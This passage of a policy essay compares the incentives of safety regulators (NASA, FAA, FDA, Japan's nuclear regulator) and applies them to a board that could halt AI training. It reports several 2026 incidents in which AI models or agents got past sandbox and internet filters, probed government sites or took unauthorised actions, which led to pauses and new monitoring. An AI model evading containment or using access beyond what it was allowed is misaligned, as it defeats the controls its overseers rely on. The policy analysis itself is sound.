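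*Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann 1993) uses NASA to develop a theory of reliability that covers both kinds of mistake a space agency can make, launching when it should wait and waiting when it should launch. The political scientist Martin Landau had already shown how overlapping units can protect an organisation from failure, but the same structure may not protect it from both mistakes. As with Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchies, requiring one more office to approve a launch will stop some bad launches and some good ones.

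Political pressure affects which mistake an agency tries harder to avoid. Heimann's *Acceptable Risks* compares NASA with the FDA and its handling of AIDS drugs. Politicians tell such agencies not to delay valuable technology and not to allow a serious accident. Before *Challenger*, NASA managers felt the first demand every day. The agency was aiming for 24 shuttle flights a year, and keeping to schedule helped it win annual funding from Congress.

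After the accident, the Presidential Commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority over safety work throughout NASA. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and local safety offices still got most of their money from the programmes they checked. In February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. Insulating foam had struck its wing during launch.

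The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) shows that shuttle managers in effect bought safety services, so the safety experts' jobs depended on the people they were supposed to check. One official represented a space centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters in safety reviews, and had to give an independent assessment of his own work. NASA's list of critical items included 4,222 possible failures that would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and had not reviewed more than a third of those waivers in ten years.

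While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the damaged wing. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The board pointed out that a safe organisation would have made the managers prove that the shuttle was safe. The safety staff at the meetings "were largely silent".

NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, much like the stop cord in Hastings-Woodhouse's design for an AI project. The board found that staff rarely used the formal system for reporting hazards and that managers sometimes ignored calls for a safety "time out".

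*System Effects*, by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, compares the two accidents and argues that NASA's managers had gradually redefined the risk. O-rings had eroded and foam had struck the shuttle on earlier flights, but the crews came home safely each time, and engineers came to treat these faults as normal. Vaughan told *Astronomy* that her research found no sign that managers had argued for a launch they knew to be risky. Managers also stopped flights when the danger was obvious, as when they found a cracked fuel duct. In the threshold formula's terms, they may have cared enough about an accident but badly underestimated its probability.

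Past success was much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before *Challenger*'s last launch. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If every flight had carried that risk, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been about 70%.

Such misjudgements were harder to correct because the safety bodies depended on the shuttle engineers. Vaughan notes that the internal safety staff could not run their own tests, so they had to rely on the engineers' analysis. An outside panel was more independent, but it inspected too rarely to notice a problem that the engineers had not called serious.

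The Columbia board presented the US Navy's submarine and reactor programmes as a better model. In those programmes, the people who set technical rules and grant waivers are separate from those responsible for cost and schedule. The Navy's reactors had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. The launches it checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches.

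Such comparisons are suggestive at best, since the rockets and missions also differed. The board did not count how many safe launches or voyages these checks had delayed, so its evidence for independence covers only the mistake of permitting too much. The board recommended that NASA create a technical authority that alone could grant waivers, was funded directly by headquarters, and had no responsibility for cost or schedule.

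### Fukushima and the Boeing 737 MAX

Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between regulating and promoting it during their careers. An independent commission appointed by the Japanese parliament reported in 2012 that the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all power at Fukushima Daiichi, but had not made the plant's owner, TEPCO, fix the problem.

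The commission found that TEPCO resisted new rules partly because they would disrupt its plants and weaken its position in lawsuits. Regulators had a similar difficulty because they had assured the public that existing reactors were safe, and a demanding new rule would have cast doubt on that. A wish to protect their reputation seems to have made Japanese officials reluctant to add rules, whereas in the United States fear of blame probably made officials reluctant to remove them.

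The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long let manufacturers' employees do much of its checking of new aircraft. These employees knew the designs well, and the FAA had too few engineers to do all the checking itself. But the Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that 39% of those who answered an internal Boeing survey had felt undue pressure. It also described cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists.

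A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 after flight-control software, acting on a faulty sensor reading, repeatedly pushed its nose down. The FAA then estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. It reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China and many other countries had done so.

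The FAA had to decide whether to ground the fleet, as well as whether to approve the plane. Grounding the fleet would have cost airlines and Boeing money immediately, whereas if the planes kept flying, the FAA could still hope that the repair would arrive before another crash.

### When patients complain about delay

Patients who complain to the FDA about delay are more persuasive than drug companies, which obviously want to sell their drugs. In October 1988, AIDS campaigners surrounded the agency's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental medicines. In 1992 the FDA adopted accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate, a measurement such as a blood count that researchers think will predict a real benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit.

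In *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), Carpenter studies whether patients influence drug approval across many diseases. He treats approval as a decision about when to stop gathering evidence. While it waits, the FDA learns more about a drug but also faces complaints, and organised patients add to the pressure to approve. Among 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000, approval came faster for diseases with wealthier patient organisations and more press coverage. Some of this difference may arise because new drugs are easiest to judge for the diseases that attract the most money.

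Patients sometimes press for slower drug approval. In 1994 some AIDS activists asked the FDA not to approve saquinavir without a larger trial, because earlier approvals had left patients with little idea of which drugs worked. Other activists strongly disagreed.

That loss is especially hard to see in Alzheimer's, because patients decline whether they take a useless drug or none at all. Biogen stopped two large trials of its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab early because they seemed certain to fail. A later analysis suggested that a high dose had slightly slowed the disease in one trial but not in the other. Of the eleven outside advisers the FDA consulted, ten said the favourable trial could not serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, and one was unsure.

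The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in 2021, through its accelerated route. The drug cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the agency accepted this as a surrogate for clinical benefit. The Alzheimer's Association, a large American charity, had campaigned for approval. Brain scans showed swelling or bleeding in 41% of patients on the high dose and 10% on a placebo, though most had no symptoms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, largely refused to pay for the drug, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024.

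The FDA probably should not have approved aducanumab on the evidence available in 2021, but the surrogate measure it relied on, amyloid clearance, did have some value. Two later drugs that clear amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slowed Alzheimer's in large trials. Patient pressure may not have been the deciding factor in the approval. A congressional investigation found in 2022 that FDA staff had worked unusually closely with Biogen, the drug's maker, and had prepared a joint briefing document with the company for the FDA's advisers.

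In 2025 the FDA came under pressure from both sides over Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The disease gradually destroys boys' muscles and usually kills them as young adults. Peter Marks, who then ran the FDA's centre for gene therapies, had overruled his reviewers to approve Elevidys in 2023. He overruled them again in 2024 to make it available to more patients, although a large trial had missed its main goal.

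Two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure in 2025 after taking Elevidys, and another patient died in a trial of a related Sarepta treatment. On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments. The company refused, then agreed three days later. Many families and some conservative politicians and commentators objected. On 28 July the FDA said shipments could resume for patients who could still walk. Marks's successor, Vinay Prasad, who had been stricter, left the agency the next day and returned less than two weeks later.

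Judging by the dates, the FDA may have given in to pressure, but it had also concluded that the recent death of a boy in Brazil was unrelated to Elevidys, and Prasad's critics had attacked his politics as well as his decisions. In November 2025 the agency added its strongest warning to the label and limited the treatment to patients who could walk. That was stricter than the policy before the deaths but much looser than the complete stop it had requested in July.

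### What decides the direction

The table compares the cases by who could see the harm from a lenient decision, who could complain about a strict one, and who controlled the officials' budgets and careers.

| Safety body or regulator | Who could see the harm from leniency | Who could complain about strictness | Who controlled budgets and careers | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State utility commissions with short terms | Hardly anyone; households paid slightly too much | The utility | State politicians or voters, then future employers | Too lenient |
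| NASA's safety offices | Everyone, but only after an accident | Shuttle managers, immediately | Largely the shuttle programme | Too lenient |
| Japan's nuclear regulator before 2011 | Specialists beforehand, everyone afterwards | Power companies | The ministry that promoted nuclear power | Too lenient |
| FAA and its Boeing delegates | Everyone, but only after a crash | Boeing and the airlines | Boeing, for its own employees; FAA managers and Congress, for FAA staff | Too lenient |
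| FDA before 1992, most drugs | Doctors, patients and the press | Drug companies; few patients knew what they were missing | FDA managers and Congress | Probably too slow |
| FDA, aducanumab | Few people, because patients declined anyway | Biogen and organised patients | FDA managers and Congress, with industry fees paying for much of the review | Probably too lenient |
| FDA, Elevidys in 2025 | Families and doctors, after deaths from liver failure | Sarepta and organised patients | FDA managers and political appointees, with industry fees again | Disputed |

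NASA's case shows that visible accidents are not enough to make a safety body cautious. Its safety staff were still weak 17 years after the very public *Challenger* disaster. Accidents were rare, while the people who paid for the safety work cared about the schedule every day. Control over budgets cannot explain why the FDA approves drugs for some diseases faster than others, because the same agency reviews all the drugs. Organised complaints are a better explanation.

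The seven cases cannot show how often safety bodies are too lenient. Three of them, NASA, Japan's nuclear regulator and the FAA, became well known because of disasters, and the official inquiries that followed revealed the regulators' failings. Governments rarely hold inquiries into projects that never went ahead, so even a fair search for regulatory failures will find more wrongful permissions than wrongful blocks.

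## Which way the pressure would run on a body that can stop AI training

A joint AI laboratory would probably push its safety body to permit too much most of the time, and to block too much for a while after an accident. This is a guess, because no such laboratory has trained a frontier model. It is based on three questions that helped explain the earlier cases: who sees the loss from a wrong decision, who complains about it, and who controls the officials' careers. Some direct evidence now exists, because AI companies interrupted several training runs in 2026 and the US government began to vet models before release.

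### Idle computers and impatient members

Everyone at a joint laboratory can see what a stopped training run costs. Suppose the laboratory has spent $10 billion on computers that it expects to replace after four years. Each idle day wastes almost $7 million, and a two-week stop wastes about $96 million. The director can quote that figure at every meeting. Nobody can put a similar figure on the harm to patients who will get a medicine a month late, because nobody knows yet which medicines the model would have helped to find.

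Klein and Tabarrok's argument depends on people like those patients staying silent. In a joint laboratory, the research team would complain on its own behalf, and its complaints would partly substitute for the ones those people don't make. They would be a poor substitute, though, because the team would object as loudly to losing a training run of little public value as to losing one that might save lives.

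The cost of idle computers is also easy to exaggerate, since they can often do other work. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A laboratory in that position could use the chips from a training run on hold to serve users or run safety tests. A safety body that kept a list of such jobs ready would face less pressure to end a hold early.

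The team would also know more about its training run than anyone else, so it could often show that the board had been too strict, while few outsiders could show that the board had been too lenient unless something went wrong. In Leaver's model of officials who avoid complaints, this imbalance makes less able officials lenient. Hastings-Woodhouse likewise expects the incentives inside such a project to favour less cautious people.

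Most member states would add to the pressure to permit training, because they would have paid for the laboratory and their ministers would want results before the next budget or election. But a government whose companies compete with the laboratory might not mind a delay, and one that received few of the benefits might care mainly about the risk.

Careers are harder to protect here than in most fields. Few people can judge a safety case for a frontier model, and many of them work for AI developers or may want to. If the laboratory had a legal monopoly, as in the MAGIC proposal, former board members could do frontier research only there. Officials on loan from national governments would have jobs to return to, but their ministries could punish them for either kind of mistake. If the laboratory's projects also paid for the safety staff, the body would have the same weakness as NASA's safety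 offices.

### A rival outside the laboratory

The research team's most persuasive argument is that if the board refuses, a less careful competitor will do the work instead. US President Donald Trump made the political version of this argument the day OpenAI announced its September pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes him saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there.

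The argument is sometimes right. In the running example, where a safe run brings a benefit of 1 and an unsafe one a loss of 99, the impartial threshold is 1% because a refusal is worth zero. Suppose instead that a refusal creates a 50% chance that a rival will train a similar model it would not otherwise have trained, and that the rival's run would be one and a half times as likely to be unsafe. The threshold then doubles to 2%. If the rival's run would be twice as likely to be unsafe, refusing never helps, because the expected loss stays the same and about half the expected benefit is lost.

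But the rival may train its model whatever the board decides. In that case, refusing still removes the risk from the laboratory's own run and gives up less benefit, because the world will get much of it from the rival anyway. If the laboratory's run would add only a fifth of the original benefit, the threshold falls to about 0.2%. So competition justifies a more lenient threshold only when permitting the run would prevent a more dangerous one elsewhere. The research team could cite the rival in both situations, and a board under pressure might not ask which one it was in.

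### OpenAI's two pauses

An accident or near miss creates pressure in the other direction, toward stopping work. OpenAI stopped some of its frontier work twice in 2026, both times after models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet.

The first stop followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August it also concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity danger in its framework. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while staff extended monitoring and attacked their own research environments to find weaknesses.

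OpenAI gave no exact dates, and the two-week figure understates how much stopped. When the company announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of jobs involving Astra had not restarted.

The company wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. It estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. Ten weeks of monitoring would therefore use as much computing power as two weeks of that activity, so permanent monitoring may well cost more than the pause did. Customers will not pay for the monitoring directly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

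The second stop began on 20 September. An AI agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter that restricted its internet access and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The company's safety case had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

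Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The broadest part of the pause may have been shorter, since Condon dates the decision to halt development to 25 September. OpenAI later said the competitive disadvantage of pausing was real, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage, but in that account it gave no figure for this pause either.

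Reactions from others were mixed. In August Anthropic maintained that it did not need to slow down, but two weeks later Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had paused parts of its own work after similar incidents and had since resumed most of it under new safeguards. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), by contrast, questioned OpenAI's decisions, including how quickly it resumed testing the models involved in the Hugging Face attack when it had only partly fixed the problem. Lawmakers and technical experts were also pressing the companies to slow down.

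These episodes suggest that a developer under heavy commercial pressure will order a hold once it can cite an incident, and will lift it within weeks. They are weaker evidence about how an independent board would act, because the company's own staff made the decisions. They also provide no evidence about runs that OpenAI should have stopped but didn't.

Anthropic's next delay had no such trigger. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start pre-training its next generation of models in January instead of November. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what people intend), and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because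 leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead.

This delay shows that caution does not always need an accident, but it came after months of incidents across the industry and also served a political purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's measures as a demonstration of the principles that he wants Congress to impose on every developer. He considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, but thinks that development must slow down. A company that wants its competitors to face the same limits has a reason to show that it can operate under them.

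### When nobody is left to assign blame

A board that responded only to blame could be too strict about small dangers and too lenient about the largest one, a catastrophe that leaves no people to assign blame or no institutions to act on it.

Suppose two training runs would each bring 1 unit of benefit if they go well. The first has a 5% chance of an embarrassing break-in that does 3 units of harm. Its average value is 0.80, so the board should allow it. The second has a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that does 10,000 units of harm. Its average value is about -9, so the board should refuse it. But if board members feel only a tenth of any benefit, blame equal to the full harm of a break-in, and no blame for a catastrophe because nobody would be left to blame them, they will block the first run and allow the second.

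Real board members also care about other people and want to stay alive, so they would not ignore a catastrophe. But an official's personal losses are limited, and dismissal, fines and public inquiries cannot deter anyone if nobody would survive to impose them. A rule that requires the board to block training when a model shows certain abilities in testing would not depend on what happens afterwards, although someone would still have to choose the abilities and run the tests.

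Near misses help because they bring blame without much damage. For example, the break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI to isolate its models better. But a board could become good at preventing failures that give early warnings while remaining inexperienced with those that don't.

### What drug-style approval needs

People who want an AI regulator often mention the FDA, so it matters whether the FDA's method would work for AI. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine what this method, which they call approval regulation, requires. (Carpenter also modelled the FDA's mistakes with Ting.) The regulator makes a firm run tests before it may take the next step, then uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. Carpenter and Ezell find several conditions that make this workable for drugs, and doubt that frontier AI yet meets them.

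The regulator needs an identifiable product. A drug stays the same molecule after approval, but developers and users can change an AI model's behaviour by training it further or connecting it to new software. A supposedly new model may also be almost identical to an old one. It is therefore hard to decide when a model needs fresh approval, or whether test results from one model apply to another.

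It also needs **measurable risks**. Drug reviewers know that many medicines strain the liver, how to detect the damage, and how to estimate its frequency from large samples. AI testers have no comparable list of harms. One of their main methods is red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and it tends to cover dangers that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell point out that financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis had the same weakness, because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

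A body that can stop AI training also needs testing it can observe. The FDA knows which drugs are being tested because companies must register them. AI developers are often reluctant to share information and don't document their tests consistently. Enforcement is difficult even for an established regulator. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out follow-up studies. The United States employs more than 60,000 bank examiners, but has no workforce of that size monitoring AI developers.

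A joint laboratory would remove some of these difficulties. It would be obvious which organisation was being regulated, and the safety staff could work alongside the researchers. A training run is also easier to define than a product, since it has a start and uses a measurable amount of computing power. The research team would need the board's approval for its next run, which would give it a reason to be honest about the current one. Carpenter and Ezell describe a similar incentive for drug companies.

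Putting everything in one laboratory would not make the risks measurable, and could make them harder to measure by leaving fewer runs to learn from. Ten similar runs would all go well about 6% of the time even if each carried a 25% risk. To rule out a risk of even 1% per run with the usual 95% confidence, the board would need about 300 safe runs, and by then the technology would have changed completely.

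Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval regulation could work for AI. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and lighter rules, such as compulsory incident reports, might teach regulators what to measure. They concede that learning by experience is a poor plan if the worst harms are hard to recover from. They also note that approval may have to come before a large training run, because someone could steal an unreleased model, whereas a failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone.

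### When nobody knows the probability

The threshold rule needs a probability, and the board may not have one for a frontier run. The economist Frank Knight distinguished ordinary risk from uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot say how likely they are. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that with AI, nobody can even list all the possible outcomes.

If the board's experts can agree only on a range for the risk, the board could assume the worst figure in that range. Or it could choose the option with the smaller maximum regret, meaning the one that could turn out less badly compared with the best choice had the board known the true risk. With stakes of 1 and 99, the board would refuse the run under this second rule if the midpoint of the range exceeded 1%.

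| Range for the risk | Assume the worst | Minimise the largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.8% | Allow | Allow |
| 0.1% to 1.5% | Refuse | Allow |
| 0.1% to 5% | Refuse | Refuse |

In the middle row, allowing the run could lose 0.5 units on average, while refusing it could give up 0.9. But under either rule, the board must refuse any run if it cannot rule out a risk above 2%. Experts disagree about AI risk by far more than that, so a board that followed either rule strictly would stop almost every ambitious run, even if nobody blamed it unfairly. Carpenter and Ezell warn against the crudest form of this reasoning. They argue that being able to imagine the end of the world does not justify the most restrictive response, and that regulators should also consider what people would do to limit the harm.

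Delaying the run to learn more is often better than allowing or refusing it outright. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%, and a test that reduces the benefit by 5% can show which. Allowing the run untested loses about 1.6 units on average and refusing it gains nothing, but testing first gains a little over 0.4. If no such test exists, the board still has to choose a rule.

Outside pressure can also influence a decision more easily when the risk is poorly understood. A board that feared blame could cite the highest risk estimate, a team that wanted to proceed could cite the lowest, and neither could prove the other wrong. The outcome would then depend on who had the burden of proof, as it did the night before *Challenger*'s launch. That is a good reason to assign the burden of proof in writing before anyone proposes a training run.

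### The American dispute over vetting before release

The US debate in 2026 was mainly about releasing models, not training them. It began in earnest that spring, when Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are.

The AI industry weakened the plan before it took effect. A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials wanted 14 days. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how Trump postponed signing a version due on 21 May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser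 David Sacks and other technology leaders. The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days. Participation is voluntary, and the law firm Pillsbury notes that the order expressly does not create a compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model.

Even 30 days may be a long time in this industry. If a model stays useful for only six months before a better one replaces it, a 30-day wait loses about a sixth of its benefit and a 90-day wait almost half. With the stakes used above, and if the check were always right, those waits would be justified at risks above about 0.17% and 0.5% respectively. Most models stay useful for longer than that six months, so these figures are probably too high.

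The government went further than the order. It used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone, and Fable stayed offline for weeks. The Cato Institute, which calls the controls questionable, also says that OpenAI delayed the rollout of GPT-5.6 after a reported request from the White House.

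Cato's main complaint is that nobody outside the government knows what made these models too dangerous, or what would make them safe enough. It opposes FDA-style approval, but argues that the informal system is in some ways worse, because the FDA at least follows an established process and must decide on technical grounds. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had finished its testing framework in August but still had not published it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that it remained unclear which models the framework covered.

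Critics predicted delays before the order existed. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, Castro argues that government review is too slow for products that developers replace within months, and would make technical decisions political. Castro draws a comparison with aircraft safety reviews, which take five to nine years, and adds that foreign developers would carry on regardless. The comparison looks exaggerated, since the delays so far have lasted weeks. The worry about politics is better supported, because Anthropic had to negotiate privately with the White House to have the controls lifted.

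Others want stronger checks. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called in October 2026 for FDA-style approval. That could cover training as well as release, because companies need the FDA's permission both to test a drug on people and to sell it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should rely on verifiable evidence about AI rather than faith in institutions.

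OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed in November that developers should have to show adequate safeguards as their models pass successive levels of ability. They also suggested a limit, which could rise over time, on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. They said they want common standards because more cautious companies would otherwise fall behind, but, as 凤凰网 points out, they did not explain how anyone would enforce the safeguards. Amodei's plan would apply earlier in development, requiring companies to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or to use one internally.

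The release dispute is only a partial guide to a veto over training. When Fable went offline, businesses around the world lost a product they were already using, and they could complain about it. If a board stops a training run, there are no customers yet, so the complaints will come mostly from inside the laboratory and from the governments that pay for it. A developer whose release is blocked can also still use its computers for the next model, while one whose training run is stopped may not be able to. A training veto would therefore probably face less outside pressure than there was over Fable, and more inside pressure.

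### What a delay costs everyone else

The companies' complaints about delay are about their own costs. Published estimates of what society would lose by delaying advanced AI are thought experiments whose results depend almost entirely on their assumptions.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many people could live if humanity settled other galaxies. Each second of delay in developing the necessary technology would then lose an enormous number of possible lives. But Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

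In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers only people alive today. Most of them will die within decades unless something like superintelligence cures ageing, so they have much more to lose by waiting. Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tries, they should accept even a high risk of catastrophe. The best course is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, which is closer to a hold than to a halt.

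In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones weighs the risk of extinction against higher incomes. In a simple version of his model, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. If every doubling of income is equally valuable, society should use AI for about 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling is worth less than the one before, society should stop after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4%. The acceptable risk rises again if AI also makes people live much longer.

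A cruder calculation is enough to judge a short stop. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. Suppose a safe superintelligence would have saved all of them, and an unsafe one would kill everybody. Counting only lives, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.7 percentage points. The threshold is about 0.08 points for a six-week delay like Anthropic's and about 0.02 for an 11-day stop like OpenAI's.

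These assumptions mostly favour speed. No single training run is likely to end all disease on the day it finishes, and a short hold on one run may not delay the eventual benefits by its full length. But the calculation also favours delay in leaving out all benefits except longer life, such as higher incomes, and in assuming that the laboratory uses the time to fix or test something. If the laboratory does neither, the stop will not lower the risk, and even an 11-day stop cannot be worthwhile.

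## Writing the mandate: safety alone, or safety weighed against benefit

A mandate can tell a safety body to ignore forgone benefits, weigh them against the risk, or leave that weighing to someone else. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a board that considers only technical safety, as far as possible. American lawmakers have tried several versions for other technologies and changed their approach more than once.

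### One borderline run under four mandates

In the earlier example, the run with a 0.5% risk gains 1 unit if it goes well and loses 99 if it goes badly. Its expected benefit of 0.995 units is about twice its expected loss, so an impartial body would allow it.

| Mandate | What happens to the run | Who compares risk with benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | The body refuses it, unless members think a 0.5% risk counts as safe | Nobody, at least openly |
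| Safety weighed against benefit | The body allows it | The body |
| A fixed limit of 1%, below which the body must approve | The body allows it | The member states, when they set the limit |
| A safety-only body with a separate decider | The body argues against it and the decider allows it | The decider |

Members who took a safety-only mandate literally would refuse every frontier run, because none is free of risk. In practice they would have to decide how much risk counts as safe. *Optimal Agency Bias and Regulatory Review* (Bubb and Warren, 2012) describes a similar case, the Clean Air Act of 1970, in which Congress barred the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from considering economic costs when it set its rules. Nobody expected the EPA to demand perfectly clean air, so its officials had to pick a limit without openly weighing its cost.

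Some benefits are also safety benefits. If a model would help cure diseases, members could arguably count the lives it saved under a safety-only mandate. In this example, the training run would pass only if such gains made up at least about half of the total benefit.

A mandate to weigh benefits works well only if members know how large the benefit is. The research team would usually supply that estimate, and the team wants approval. If the team claimed ten times the true benefit, the risk threshold would rise from 1% to about 9%. The body would then approve a run with a 5% risk, even though such a run loses 4 units on average.

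Drug companies have to prove both that a medicine is safe and that it works. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should have to show what their systems achieve, and that regulators should not measure this mainly by profit. But it finds that the FDA's approach suits finished applications much better than the general models they are built on. Evidence of benefit would therefore be weakest before training, when nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do.

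Letting members weigh benefits doesn't remove their fear of blame, either. Members who felt only a tenth of any benefit would still refuse the training run.

A fixed limit deals with blame more directly. Members who put the risk at 0.5% would have to approve the run, and they could point to the rule if the run went wrong. But one limit can't suit every run. If this run brought only a fifth of the usual benefit, its expected harm would exceed its expected benefit by about 0.3 units, and the body would still have to approve it. Members could also get round the rule by putting the risk at 1.1%, and nobody could prove them wrong.

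The NRC's plan to drop ALARA is a step towards fixed limits. McDermott reports that the NRC would replace it with a "graded approach", in which the required precautions become stricter as the potential dose nears the limit.

If someone else made the final decision, the safety body would only have to make the case against the training run. OpenAI's 2025 framework works roughly this way, except that the leaders who decide also want the model. A joint laboratory would need the decision to be made by someone who doesn't run the research programme.

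### Regulators that also had to promote

The US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both developing civilian nuclear power and keeping it safe. Critics said it neglected safety, and at long public hearings in 1972 and 1973 some of its own experts questioned its rules on emergency cooling. Congress abolished it in 1974, giving regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and most of its other work to a new energy research agency.

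The FAA once had a similar double role, because the law required it to promote aviation as well as regulate it. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. An FAA office had recommended three months earlier that the airline be recertified, but ValuJet had kept flying. That autumn Congress removed most of the promotional wording from the law and made safety the FAA's highest priority.

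The Minerals Management Service sold leases for offshore drilling, collected the royalties and regulated safety on the rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. The interior secretary, Ken Salazar, then broke up the agency, and by late 2011 separate offices handled leasing, revenue and safety.

These agencies had a duty to promote an industry, which is different from permission to weigh benefits. A duty to promote drilling gives an official a reason to want more wells, while an official who weighs benefits against risks has no reason to want any particular well and should refuse one whose expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. The three reforms are therefore good evidence against making a safety body responsible for the laboratory's success, but weak evidence against letting it consider the benefits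 lost by a refusal.

Changing the wording of the law also achieved less than Congress hoped. The FAA's failures over the 737 MAX came two decades after it lost its duty to promote aviation. At the time of those failures, Boeing still paid many of the people who checked its planes for the FAA.

### Counting benefits again

Britain has since required many of its regulators, through the Deregulation Act 2015, to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth". The duty took effect in 2017, and the government extended it to the energy, water and communications regulators in 2024. The duty is weak, because a regulator can consider growth and still decide that something else matters more. A safety body with this duty would have to consider the 0.995 units of benefit from the borderline run, but could still refuse the run.

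The United States went further with the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include regulating "in a manner that is efficient and does not unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear power's new rule book* (2026) notes that the NRC's mission had covered only public health and safety since 1974.

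People disagreed about how much this changed. Christopher Hanson, then chair of the NRC, stressed that Congress had not changed the agency's independence or authority (*Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083*). The Breakthrough Institute's *Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit to Society* interpreted the Act's purpose as advancing the benefits of nuclear energy, which is much closer to promotion.

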